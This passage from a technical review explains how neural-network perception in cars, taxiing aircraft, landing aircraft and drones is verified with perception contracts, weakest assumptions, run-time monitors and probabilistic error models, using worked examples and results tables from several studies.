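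They also simplified the sensor from 1,081 beams to 21 for the proof, because the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of beams.

### Why it helps to have a few measured inputs

The networks for the car in the crosswind and for car following each have two inputs, and the dosing device's network has five. Each input is a physical quantity with a known range, so an engineer can write down the assumption and derive the guarantee from the physics. A verifier can also check the guarantee, because the networks are small and input splitting works well with so few inputs.

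A property like ψ can protect a system even if its network is too large to verify. In the crosswind example, ψ relates two readings to one output, so the car's software can check it at every step while driving. If |c + 2s′ − s| is 1.25 or more, the software replaces the network's output with s − 2s′, which always satisfies ψ. With this guard, the safety proof holds for any network. ModelPlex's formulas were designed for run-time checks like this. Proving ψ(N) in advance is still useful, because it shows that the guard will never need to replace the network's output.

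Neither the proof nor the guard applies directly to camera images, because nobody can write ψ as a condition on pixels. Robustness is easier to state. *Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naik and Nuzzo, 2020) expresses several notions of robustness as contracts, both for controllers and for networks that process sensor data, and gives a sound and complete algorithm for checking one class of them. But a robust network can still give wrong outputs. A crosswind controller that always outputs 0 is perfectly robust, yet with readings of 0 and then 3, the expression in ψ equals 6, far above 1.25.

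Developers now also build foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, into robots and vehicles. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend writing assume-guarantee contracts for these models. Each contract records the conditions in which a model is expected to work and the properties its outputs are meant to have, but they state that such contracts are not formal guarantees by themselves. Engineers could still prove that any component that meets the contract keeps the system safe, but nobody has proved that the model meets it. Zheng and colleagues therefore add a monitor that hands control to a simpler, verified controller when the system starts to behave unsafely.

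## What do perception contracts prove, and what do they leave to testing?

A property like ψ can't be written as a condition on camera images, so a perception contract instead relates the perception module's estimate to the true state. It allows an estimate only if the system stays safe when the controller acts on that estimate.

### Two conditions that give safety

A vehicle that steers by camera repeats one loop:

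- The vehicle is in a state x, such as its distance from the lane centre and its heading.
- The camera produces an image s(x, e), where e stands for the environment, including light, weather and road surface.
- The perception module h turns the image into an estimate z = h(s(x, e)).
- The controller g chooses an action g(z).
- The vehicle moves to the next state, x′ = f(x, g(z)).

Engineers usually start by proving that the loop is safe with perfect perception. They look for an invariant R that contains only safe states, and show that the vehicle never leaves R if the controller receives the true values. A perception contract M then gives each state x a set M(x) of allowed estimates. Safety with the real perception module follows from two conditions:

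- **Conformance:** for every state x in R and every environment e in the operating domain, the estimate h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).
- **Preservation:** for every state x in R and every estimate z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) lies in R.

The proof is by induction over time. The vehicle starts in R. If it is at a state x in R, then by conformance the real estimate lies in M(x), and by preservation every estimate in M(x) leads to a next state in R. The vehicle therefore stays in R, and since R contains only safe states, it never reaches an unsafe one.

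M is an intermediate assertion in the sequential rule. The camera and the perception module must guarantee it, and the controller and the vehicle rely on it. A solver can check preservation from the controller's formulas and a model of the vehicle, because preservation doesn't involve images or the network.

For example, let x be a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre, and let the controller remove half of the estimated distance z at each step, so that x′ = x − z/2. R contains the positions from −1 to 1. An estimate preserves R if x − z/2 lies between −1 and 1, so the largest contract is 2x − 2 ≤ z ≤ 2x + 2. In the middle of the lane, it allows estimates from −2 to 2. At the right edge, where x = 1, it allows estimates from 0 to 4. There, the perception module may place the car up to 3 metres too far right but at most 1 metre too far left, because a negative estimate would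 make the car steer over the edge. A single error limit that works at every position can be at most 1 metre.

### From error limits to contracts

In 2020, Sarah Dean, Nikolai Matni, Benjamin Recht and Vickie Ye published an early method, with a mathematical guarantee, for designing controllers that tolerate perception errors. In *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), Li, Yang and colleagues describe this guarantee as applying to linear systems with simple kinds of error. Real vehicles are not linear, and a camera system's errors vary with position and light.

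*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes the allowed error depend on the state. It studies a simulated electric car that finds its lane with LaneNet, a neural network that marks the lane lines in an image. The car's positions and headings are divided into a grid, and each cell has its own set of allowed estimates. Because LaneNet's average error differs from cell to cell, a regression on sample images determines the centre of each set. An optimiser then finds the estimate nearest that centre that would break the safety invariant, and the set's radius is kept just below that distance.

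They put these sets into the controller's C code to check that the program the car would run preserves the invariant. CBMC, a verifier for C programs, confirmed that the invariant holds for every estimate in the sets.

Hsieh and colleagues only measured conformance, by counting how many of LaneNet's estimates fell inside the sets. In several cells of the finest grid, more than 90% did. Each cell had at least 300 test images, so with 90% confidence the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share as the probability that the car is safe, because the images came from a uniform sample of simulated states and a car on the road does not visit states uniformly.

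The lowest scores were around the lane centre, where the car is safest, because the invariant required that the car's combined error in position and heading never grow. In the example above, the same requirement would be |x′| ≤ |x|. A car 1 centimetre right of the centre would then need an estimate between 0 and 4 centimetres, and a car exactly at the centre would need a perfect one. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the combined error stay below a fixed limit, the low scores around the centre disappeared. Low scores remained in the dangerous states, where the car was far to one side and pointing further away.

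### A learner proposes and a solver objects

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "perception contract" and a more flexible way to construct one. Hsieh and colleagues' sets of estimates are balls, which often can't separate harmless estimates from harmful ones. In regions where LaneNet made some harmful errors, the balls contained on average only 51% of the harmless estimates in the training data, and in the worst region they contained none. Astorga and colleagues wanted contracts that contain all the harmless estimates in that data.

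They collected 24,144 images in a simulator, at random positions up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre and headings up to 15 degrees from the lane's direction. The images show roads with two, four or six lanes, in daylight and at dawn. For each image they recorded the true distance and heading, and LaneNet's estimates of both. A solver then labelled each pair of true and estimated values positive if the controller, acting on the estimate, would preserve the invariant, and negative otherwise.

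They divided the positions and headings into 40 regions and searched for a contract in each one:

1. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree that classifies all the labelled pairs correctly. The tree is the proposed contract, and it allows the pairs that it classifies as positive.
2. The solver looks for a pair that the tree allows but that would break the invariant.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair to its data as a negative example and builds a new tree. If there is none, the tree is a valid contract.

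The division of labour resembles Păsăreanu and colleagues' use of L*, where a model checker corrected the proposed assumptions. In the small example, suppose the region covers positions from 0.8 to 1 and the perception module has produced the harmless estimates 0.8 and 1.1. With only positive examples, the learner accepts every estimate. The solver returns a counterexample, the position 0.9 with the estimate −0.5, which would take the car to 1.15. The learner sets a lower limit halfway between −0.5 and 0.8, giving z ≥ 0.15. The solver then returns the estimate 10, which would move the car far to the left, and the learner adds the limit z < 5.55. Next, the solver returns the position 0.8 with the estimate 5, which leads to −1.7. The learner's next proposal, 0.15 ≤ z < 3.05, passes.

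The real trees test sums and differences of the true and estimated values. One contract covers cars that are 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre and turned slightly towards it. It adds the errors in distance and heading, counting an error as positive if it makes the controller steer too far left. If the sum is below 0.163, the heading error must be below 0.132 radians, about 7.6 degrees. If the sum is between 0.163 and 0.415, a further test applies. Any larger sum violates the contract. Errors in the other direction have no limit, because steering too hard to the right for a single step does no harm there. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand.

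A region is labeled safe if every training estimate in it preserved the invariant, and unsafe otherwise. The strict invariant requires that the car's combined error never grow, while the relaxed one requires this only when the error is large. Some trees used only the errors, and others used the true values and the estimates separately.

| Invariant | Speed (m/s) | Tree uses | Safe regions with a contract | Unsafe regions with a contract |
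|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2.8 | errors | 18 of 22 | 13 of 18 |
| Strict | 2.8 | values and estimates | 19 of 22 | 12 of 18 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 | errors | 30 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.8 | values and estimates | 26 of 30 | 7 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | errors | 28 of 30 | 8 of 10 |
| Relaxed | 2.5 to 3.0 | values and estimates | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |

The average search took between 72 seconds and 17 minutes per region, depending on the setting. The longest needed 141 rounds.

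### What the precision figures measure

To find out whether the contracts also fit new images, Astorga and colleagues simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds each, with LaneNet and the controller in the loop. They report the precision of each set of contracts, which is the share of new pairs that the contracts classified correctly:

| Invariant | Tree uses | Safe regions | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
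| Strict | errors | 90.44% | 90.72% |
| Strict | values and estimates | 91.58% | 53.58% |
| Relaxed | errors | 99.91% | 79.59% |
| Relaxed | values and estimates | 99.89% | 88.57% |

The solver has already checked that a contract allows no harmful estimate, so nearly all the mistakes in this table should be harmless estimates that the contract rejected. The 53.58% figure means that the contracts rejected many such estimates, so they had overfitted to the training images.

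Precision also differs from conformance. Suppose a test contains 1,000 estimates, 500 of them harmful, and the contract rejects all the harmful ones and accepts 499 of the harmless ones. Its precision is 99.9%, but only 49.9% of the estimates conform to it. Conformance can never be higher than precision, and in the unsafe regions it may be much lower. The controller uses 20 estimates per second, so even 99.9% conformance would mean a violation about every 50 seconds.

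A second study, of a robot that drives between rows of crops, gave similar results from 7,733 images. With the relaxed invariant, the search found contracts in all 14 safe regions, and their precision was 100%. The robot uses a different vision network and moves differently from the car, which suggests the method doesn't depend on LaneNet.

### How much of this is proved

Astorga and colleagues state that conformance cannot be formally proved, because there is no specification of which images belong to which true state. The solver checks preservation, but all the evidence about LaneNet itself comes from simulated images, and a simulated road at dawn may differ from a real one in ways that affect the network.

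In the unsafe regions, LaneNet is known not to conform to its contract. It produced estimates there that break the invariant, and a valid contract has to exclude them, so the contract covers only LaneNet's harmless behaviour. With the relaxed invariant, this applies to 10 of the 40 regions, mostly those where the car is near the edge and facing outwards. According to Astorga and colleagues, the network often fails there and the controller drives the car off the road. The safety theorem does not cover a drive that enters one of these regions and encounters an image that produces an excluded estimate. Li and colleagues include conformance in their definition of a contract, so these would not be contracts under that definition.

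Relaxing the invariant also weakened the contracts' requirements. The combined error is √(d² + ψ²), where d is the distance from the centre in metres and ψ is the heading error in radians. The relaxed invariant lets this error grow as long as it stays at or below 1. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a car at 2.8 metres per second moves at most 14 centimetres and turns at most 0.046 radians. If it starts within 0.8 metres of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction, its combined error is at most about 0.84, and one step can't raise it above 1, whatever the controller does. Any estimate, even a random number, therefore preserves the relaxed invariant in this part of the lane, which contains two thirds of the sampled positions. This probably explains much of the success in the safe regions, where the average tree had fewer than two branches.

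The relaxed invariant still implies that the car stays in the lane, but the proof that the invariant holds is incomplete. Under the invariant, a car that starts among the sampled states has a combined error of at most 1.23, so it stays within 1.23 metres of the centre, and the edge of the lane is 2 metres away. The induction requires a contract for every state the car can reach, but the 40 regions cover only headings up to 15 degrees. The relaxed contract permits any estimate in the middle of the lane, and six steps of full steering from there would turn the car past 15 degrees. Completing the proof would require adding contracts for larger headings or showing that the car never reaches them.

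Preservation is not always proved either. The solver, Gurobi, approximates functions such as the sine and works with rounded numbers, so it sometimes returned a counterexample that the contract already excluded. Astorga and colleagues filtered these out with a second solver. When Gurobi returned only spurious counterexamples, they accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they have technically not proved it. The analysis also assumes that a textbook model of a car on a straight lane covers everything the real car can do.

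### Choosing the operating domain for a landing aircraft

Li and colleagues applied the idea to an aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts more than 2 kilometres from the runway and descends at an angle of 3 degrees. At each moment it must be inside a box around the ideal path, and the boxes shrink towards the runway. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the image, and a geometric calculation turns them into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation.

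Their algorithm chooses the contract and the operating domain together. It varies the brightness and the angle of the sun, samples images and fits a ball of allowed estimates around a regression line, as Hsieh and colleagues did. But it also uses the data to set the radius, so that the ball contains a chosen share of the samples. The algorithm then over-approximates the set of positions that the aircraft could reach with any allowed estimates. If these positions all lie inside the boxes, the contract is finished. If at some moment they all lie outside, the algorithm reports a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the starting positions into smaller sets, removes light conditions in which the perception module makes large errors, and tries again.

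Twelve rounds produced a contract and a domain for one set of starting positions. The target conformance was 90%, and the measured conformance on about 40,000 samples was 92.4%. The domain excludes some conditions that an engineer might not have guessed. In bright surroundings, certain sun angles cause glare on the runway and the network loses the key points, but in dimmer surroundings the same angles help the network find them.

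In simulation, all 30 landings inside the domain stayed in the boxes, while 8 of the 10 landings outside it left them. The domain therefore seems to describe a real difference, although 30 successes are compatible with a failure rate inside it of up to about 10%.

The theorem only partly explains these safe landings. In the 30 simulations, 98.6% of about 30,000 estimates satisfied the contract, which leaves an average of roughly 14 violations per landing. The theorem requires the estimates to satisfy the contract at every step, so it probably covers few or none of the landings. One landing left the calculated set of reachable positions but stayed inside the boxes. The aircraft was safe because it could tolerate occasional bad estimates, a tolerance the proof does not account for.

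The second system in the study is a drone that flies through a series of gates, guided by a camera and an algorithm that combines images over time. Its perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues lowered the conformance target to 70%. They needed 23 rounds of shrinking to find a domain of light and fog conditions around clear, bright air. All 20 simulated flights inside this domain were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe.

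Li and colleagues note that the measured conformance applies only while the system encounters states and conditions with the same frequencies as in the sample. The landing contract also covers only the two environmental factors they varied. The model has no variable for a dirty lens or a vehicle on the runway, so the contract's domain neither includes nor excludes these cases.

### Contracts that also require the system to settle

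Proving an invariant shows that an aircraft stays near its path, but not that it returns to the path after a disturbance. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace preservation with a stronger condition. They use a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far a system is from its target that keeps falling until the system gets there. Control engineers usually already have one from proving that the controller works with perfect perception. The new condition requires the function to fall for every estimate the contract allows, in every state outside the target region. If the perception module conforms to the contract, the aircraft approaches the target region, here a deviation of less than 3.6 metres, and stays there.

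To check the condition, the algorithm divides the states into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a bound propagation tool for neural networks, to bound how fast the measure changes in each cell. If the bounds don't guarantee that the measure falls everywhere outside the target, the algorithm shrinks the operating domain and fits a new contract.

They tested the method on a landing system with two sets of images, one from a simulator with varying brightness and sun angle, and the other from Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying brightness and snow cover. They report that the algorithm found a contract and an operating domain for both. The Google Earth images are better evidence than the simulated ones because they show real runways, but software added the changes in brightness and the snow.

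Conformance again has only statistical support. The fitting step gives a contract that contains at least a chosen share of estimates, with a chosen level of confidence. But a later theorem states that the algorithm's output is a Lyapunov perception contract, which by definition requires conformance in every state and every environment. The theorem therefore holds only if we also assume full conformance. The aircraft model is also simplified, because the controller sets the speed and turning rates directly, with no delay from the engines or control surfaces.

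### From the estimate back to the state

A contract M gives the allowed estimates for a known state. A vehicle that is driving has an estimate but does not know its state. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) therefore presents a method for learning an inverse perception contract, which takes an estimate and returns a set that should contain the true value. A controller can use that set at run time.

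Sun and colleagues tried this on a real quadcopter that had to land on a pad, within a box about 10 centimetres wide. The perception module is a standard program, not a neural network. It finds a printed marker on the pad, and its main errors come from a lag between the camera and the system that tracks the quadcopter. The contract is a neural network that returns an ellipsoid for each estimate. It was trained on 5,000 measurements from flights in which a motion-capture system supplied the true positions. The training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true position and also large ones, since an ellipsoid as big as the room would always contain the true position but would be useless.

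The quadcopter lands only if the ellipsoid fits inside the target box. Otherwise it moves closer and measures again. If the ellipsoid contains the pad's true position, a landing is guaranteed to end in the box. In tests, the quadcopter landed successfully at all 10 random locations, while a version that always relied on its estimate failed 9 times.

The contract holds only under the training conditions. With the training camera settings, 0.19% of the ellipsoids missed the true position, but this rose step by step to 11.05% when software changes delayed the images. The error rate is also an average over all measurements, whereas a landing depends only on those with small ellipsoids, which might be wrong more or less often than the rest. Nothing guarantees that a new measurement will be better than the previous one, so the quadcopter could in principle keep measuring forever.

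*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026; manuscript online by 2024) uses the same reversal to correct a car's perception. Its cruise control follows the lane with LaneNet and detects the car in front with YOLO, a widely used object detector. In rain and fog, YOLO may misestimate the distance to that car or miss it entirely.

To correct an estimate, a network trained in advance converts it into a set of states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in the set. If YOLO reports a gap of 30 metres and the set runs from 18 to 34 metres, the car behaves as if the gap were 18 metres. Miao and colleagues prove that the set contains the true state if it is calculated from the contract M and the perception module conforms to M. Because calculating the set from a contract is difficult, they train the network directly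 on data instead, so the proof applies only to the ideal version of the method.

In simulation, the researchers tested the correction on 45 scenarios in which the original system violated safety. It prevented the violation in 33 of them (73%). They think it may have failed in the other 12 because the learned sets did not contain the true state, which is a failure of conformance. The corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average, so the car was not simply braking all the time. The results support using the method as an additional layer of protection, but they also suggest that this protection depends heavily on conformance.

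### Using a contract without proving conformance

Supporters of perception contracts reasonably argue that contracts are useful even if nobody can prove conformance, because engineers have to test perception anyway and a contract defines what to test for. For example, the contract specifies whether an estimate that is 30 centimetres off is acceptable in the state where the error occurred. Engineers can therefore check one image at a time, without a complete drive.

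A check against the contract can also detect errors that a test drive would miss. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the right-hand lane of a three-lane road, heading towards the middle lane. LaneNet detected only two lanes and placed the car in the left one. The car was moving slowly, so the mistake did no harm, and a test of the car's behaviour alone would have passed. At higher speed the same estimate would have broken the invariant. The contract covers a range of speeds, so the estimate violated it even at low speed.

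Checking one estimate takes about 3 milliseconds, fast enough to monitor perception during a drive. But the check needs the vehicle's true state, which the camera is there to help estimate, so Astorga and colleagues propose using it on test tracks with accurate position sensors. On ordinary roads, a monitor would need an inverse contract or another sensor. The contracts could also guide a search for failures, in which software generates images to find ones that violate the contracts.

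These uses require a useful contract but not a proof. If a contract rejects many harmless estimates, as one set did in the unsafe regions, engineers will spend time on false alarms and may start to ignore it. If it allows every estimate, as the relaxed contracts do near the lane centre, passing the test tells engineers little. A violation need not lead to an accident, because the contract covers only one step ahead and a vehicle can often recover, as the landing aircraft did.

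As with ψ, engineers who retrain the network only have to repeat the half of the argument that concerns it, which here means testing its new estimates against the old contract. But the retrained network may make different harmless errors that the old contract excludes, and then the engineers have to run the learner and the solver again.

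## Can the requirement on a perception network be derived without analysing the network?

Astorga and colleagues fitted their contracts to one network's estimates, but engineers can also derive the requirement from the rest of the system alone. Researchers tried this on TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the painted centre line of an airport taxiway.

TaxiNet is a 24-layer network that takes a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and the angle between its heading and the line in degrees. Păsăreanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* reports average errors of about 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on a set of 11,108 images. A controller steers according to these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture. The aircraft must stay within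 8 metres of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of it.

### Leaving the network out

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues divide the system into M₁, the controller and the aircraft, and M₂, the camera and the network. They first check M₁ with perfect estimates to look for faults unrelated to perception, and find none. They then remove M₂ and let the estimate take any value at any step. Some sequences of estimates now lead to a violation, and the weakest assumption permits all the others.

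The algorithm works on finite automata and has four steps:

1. Add an error state that M₁ enters when it breaks a requirement, and hide every event except the true states and the estimates.
2. Mark as errors all states from which M₁ can reach the error state before the next estimate arrives, because the network can no longer prevent the violation there.
3. Make the automaton deterministic. If the visible events leave several states possible, merge them into one, and treat it as an error if any of its members is an error.
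4. Permit all sequences that M₁ can never produce, then delete the error states. The remaining automaton is the assumption.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that this is the weakest assumption. Unlike their 2018 contracts, it never mentions images.

### The assumption on a small grid

Their smallest model has three positions and three headings. Position M is within 2.7 metres of the line, and L and R are the strips between 2.7 and 8 metres to its left and right. The heading is "ahead" if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line, and otherwise "left" or "right". The controller chooses one of three commands from the estimate:

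- **Go straight** for (M, ahead), (L, right) and (R, left).
- **Turn right** for (L, ahead), (L, left) and (M, left).
- **Turn left** for (R, ahead), (R, right) and (M, right).

A turn changes the heading by one notch, and the aircraft then moves one position in the direction of its new heading. It starts at (M, ahead). It can never be at (L, right) or (R, left), because an aircraft that is heading right has just moved right, and the reverse. The table shows where each command takes it from the other seven states:

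| True state | Turn left | Go straight | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| (M, ahead) | (L, left) | (M, ahead) | (R, right) |
| (R, right) | (R, ahead) | unsafe | unsafe |
| (R, ahead) | (M, left) | (R, ahead) | unsafe |
| (M, left) | unsafe | (L, left) | (M, ahead) |
| (L, left) | unsafe | unsafe | (L, ahead) |
| (L, ahead) | unsafe | (L, ahead) | (M, right) |
| (M, right) | (M, ahead) | (R, right) | unsafe |

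Every row contains a safe command, so step 2 of the algorithm marks no further errors here. The assumption rules out any estimate that triggers an unsafe command in the current state.

Suppose the aircraft is at (M, ahead) and the network wrongly reports (L, ahead). The controller turns right, which takes the aircraft to (R, right). This mistake is harmless so far, and the assumption permits it. But only a left turn is safe from (R, right), so the next estimate must be (R, ahead), (R, right) or (M, right). If the network reports (L, ahead) again, the controller turns right again and the aircraft exceeds 35 degrees. Of the 81 possible sequences of two estimates, the assumption permits 45.

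### Sizes and times

Păsăreanu and colleagues repeated the calculation with finer divisions of the position, always with three headings, on a MacBook Air:

| Position intervals | Possible estimates | States of M₁ | States of the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 15 | 261 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 21 | 495 | 19 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 |
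| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

The assumption has one state for each true state the aircraft can reach. M₁ also tracks the latest estimate, so its size grows with the number of reachable true states multiplied by the number of possible estimates. The size of the network doesn't affect any of these figures, since only the number of different estimates it can produce matters.

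In the last step of the table, M₁ became about four times as large and the calculation took 28 times as long. A model that also included speed, wind or a second aircraft would need many more states. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge this risk of state explosion and suggest grouping estimates that lead to the same decision. On the small grid, this would reduce nine estimates to three.

### Checking the assumption during operation

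The full assumption refers to true states, which the aircraft doesn't know while it taxis. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore hide the true states as well and compute a second assumption about the estimates alone. This assumption is an automaton that a monitor can follow as the estimates arrive. If the network produces a forbidden estimate, the monitor blocks it before the controller acts and puts the system into a fail-safe state, for example by handing control to the pilot. They confirmed that the model with the monitor never breaks either requirement, whatever the network does.

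Hiding the true states can make an assumption stricter but never looser, and for some systems no assumption about the estimates alone is enough. In this model, hiding them does not make the assumption stricter, because every command has exactly one result, so the monitor can work out the true state from the starting point and the estimates so far.

The monitor's main drawback is how often it stops the aircraft. Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's error rates on the 11,108 images and calculated that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as runs get longer. This holds for both versions of the network they tried, though the probability rises more slowly for the more accurate one. They report the error rates for one network, which mistakes an "ahead" heading for "left" in 30% of cases. At those rates, the monitor would stop the aircraft after about 15 steps on average, assuming position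 and heading errors are independent.

The safety of the stop also needs a separate argument, because the model ends when the monitor intervenes and doesn't show that the pilot or the brakes can act in time. Braking in a straight line may not be enough, since at (R, right) going straight for one more step takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, restrict the commands instead of blocking estimates. Their perception network returns a set of possible states for each image. They use labelled images to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system may then use only commands that are safe in every state in the set. On the small grid, the set {(M, ahead), (R, right)} leaves only a left turn. The set {(L, left), (R, right)} leaves no command, and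 the aircraft is "stuck". They suggest ending autonomous control in such cases.

This method works from the current image, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the true state from past commands. But its guarantee is only probabilistic and, like the conformance rates measured for perception contracts, may not hold for the mix of images the aircraft encounters in operation.

### What the grid leaves out

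A network that ignores its input and always reports (M, ahead) satisfies the assumption. The controller then always goes straight, and because the model contains no disturbances, an aircraft that starts on the line stays there forever. On a real taxiway, wind or a slope would eventually push it off, and the monitor wouldn't detect this because the estimates would look perfect. The lack of disturbances is also why the monitor can reconstruct the true state, which would be enough to steer the aircraft without a camera.

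Adding one disturbance changes the result. Suppose one gust may move the aircraft from M to L or R without turning it. The monitor must then allow for (L, ahead), (M, ahead) and (R, ahead), and the only command that is safe in all three is to go straight. If the gust pushed the aircraft to L and the network correctly reported this, the monitor would stop the aircraft when it tried to correct its course.

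The boundaries between cells cause other problems. An aircraft 2.8 metres to the right of the line and pointing 12 degrees to the right is at (R, right). If the network reports 2.6 metres and 11 degrees, the estimate falls in (M, ahead) and violates the assumption, although the error is only 20 centimetres and 1 degree and the edge is more than 5 metres away. A more serious problem is that dangerous errors can satisfy the assumption. Suppose the aircraft is 7.9 metres to the right, pointing 34 degrees to the right, and the network reports 0 metres and 12 degrees. The estimate falls in (M, right), which satisfies the assumption because the controller turns left. In the model the aircraft then stays in R, but a real aircraft 10 centimetres from the edge would probably cross it while turning.

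The grid is therefore not an over-approximation of the real aircraft, and the proof applies only to the grid. Finer intervals don't solve this problem. With 101 intervals, each is about 16 centimetres wide, and the sizes in the table fit a model in which the aircraft still moves at most one interval per step. Someone would have to show that a real aircraft moves no more than one interval between two pictures.

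Other researchers keep the motion continuous. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) models the taxiing problem with a smaller network, TinyTaxiNet, and a controller whose steering varies smoothly with the estimates, so an error of 20 centimetres has only a small effect. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) allows for worst-case disturbances and perception errors, but only over a limited period. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect their method could extend to models that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, and leave this to future work.

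### Testing and training a network against the assumption

The full assumption also yields requirements for single images, which Păsăreanu and colleagues call local specifications. For example, if the aircraft is at (R, right), the estimate must be (R, ahead), (R, right) or (M, right). As with a perception contract, engineers can check a local specification on any image for which they know the aircraft's true state, whereas checking the estimates-only assumption requires a sequence of images.

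A network that meets every local specification on every image also satisfies the full assumption, so the system is safe. The converse is false, because a network that always reports (M, ahead) satisfies the assumption but fails the specification for (R, right), a state the modelled system never reaches with that network.

No network can meet all the local specifications on every image if the camera sometimes produces the same picture in states that need different estimates. If glare whites out the image at both (L, left) and (R, right), the first state needs an estimate that triggers a right turn and the second needs one that triggers a left turn, so any estimate is wrong for one of them. Meeting the specifications on every image would therefore require limits on the light and the camera as well as a better network.

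TaxiNet falls well short of its specifications even on ordinary images. The published error rates, again treated as independent, imply violations in about 26% of images at (R, right), 12% at (R, ahead), 10% at (M, right) and at most 3% in any other state. The specifications are still much more lenient than requiring the exact cell. At (R, right), the network identifies the exact cell in only 31% of images, but 74% of its estimates are safe.

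*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. In dark images of an aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead, it reported one of the two turned headings 621 times and the correct state 499 times.

The local specifications could also guide training. Training normally penalises every difference between the estimate and the truth. Păsăreanu and colleagues propose accepting any estimate that the specification permits, so that training could focus on the errors that matter, but they haven't tested this. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports improved safety in a driving simulator after fine-tuning perception models on safety rules for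 the whole vehicle. This supports the general idea, although the rules do not come from a computed assumption.

Unlike Astorga and colleagues' contracts, the weakest assumption permits every harmless sequence of estimates, so engineers never need to recompute it when they retrain the network. They would need to recompute it if they changed the controller or the model of the aircraft.

The specifications also give engineers an explicit requirement, which many safety arguments lack. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees* (2025), a survey of cyber-physical systems, found that safety guarantees include explicit assumptions about perception less often than one might expect. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, their industrial partner was using the specifications to help work out what to require of its networks. But such an assumption only separates safe networks from unsafe ones. Watson and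 colleagues point out that contracts can't show how safe a system is when its network violates them, and use probabilities instead.

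## What do contracts stated as probabilities guarantee?

Few camera networks meet a perception contract on every image. Suppose a network estimates a car's distance from the lane centre to within 20 centimetres on 9,999 images out of 10,000 but is off by 5 metres on the other one. A worst-case proof must then allow for an error of at least 5 metres at every step, and no controller can keep a car in its lane under that assumption. The true worst case could also be larger, because a new image could produce an error of 6 metres.

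A contract stated as a probability allows for rare errors. One approach measures how often the network errs in each state and uses those rates to calculate how often the whole system fails. Another finds an error bound that holds in, say, 95% of runs and uses it in a worst-case proof.

### Error rates for each true state

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) measure error rates for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They sort the 11,108 labelled images by the aircraft's true state and count how often the network reports each state. These counts form a confusion matrix, which developers usually compute anyway. Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives a probability, and these probabilities replace the camera and the network. The system can then be modelled as a Markov chain, which moves between states at random with probabilities that depend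 only on the current state. The model checker PRISM calculates the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps.

A simplified version with only the heading shows how the calculation works. Let the controller turn right when the network reports "left", turn left when it reports "right", and otherwise go straight. As on the small grid, each turn changes the heading by one notch, and turning right from a right heading counts as a failure. The table gives the measured error rates and the resulting next heading:

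| True heading | Network reports "left" | Network reports "ahead" | Network reports "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7%, then ahead | 4.3%, then left | 0%, then failure |
| Ahead | 30.4%, then right | 67.5%, then ahead | 2.1%, then left |
| Right | 10.7%, then failure | 37.7%, then right | 51.6%, then ahead |

An aircraft that starts straight ahead can fail no earlier than the second step. For that to happen, the network has to report "left" twice, first when the heading is ahead and then when it is right, which has a probability of 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%. Repeating the multiplication gives a failure probability of 10% within four steps, 28% within ten and 50% within 20.

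The full model has five positions and three headings, and the controller tolerates errors better because it uses both estimates. If the aircraft is a few metres right of the line and heading right, the chance of a further turn to the right falls from 10.7% to under 4%, because the controller makes that turn only if both estimates are wrong. As with the weakest assumption, the size of the network doesn't affect the analysis, and PRISM analyses 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second.

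### Errors that last longer than one image

The model draws a new estimate at every step, independently of the earlier ones. Consecutive images from a real taxiway show nearly the same scene, so an error in one probably makes the same error more likely in the next.

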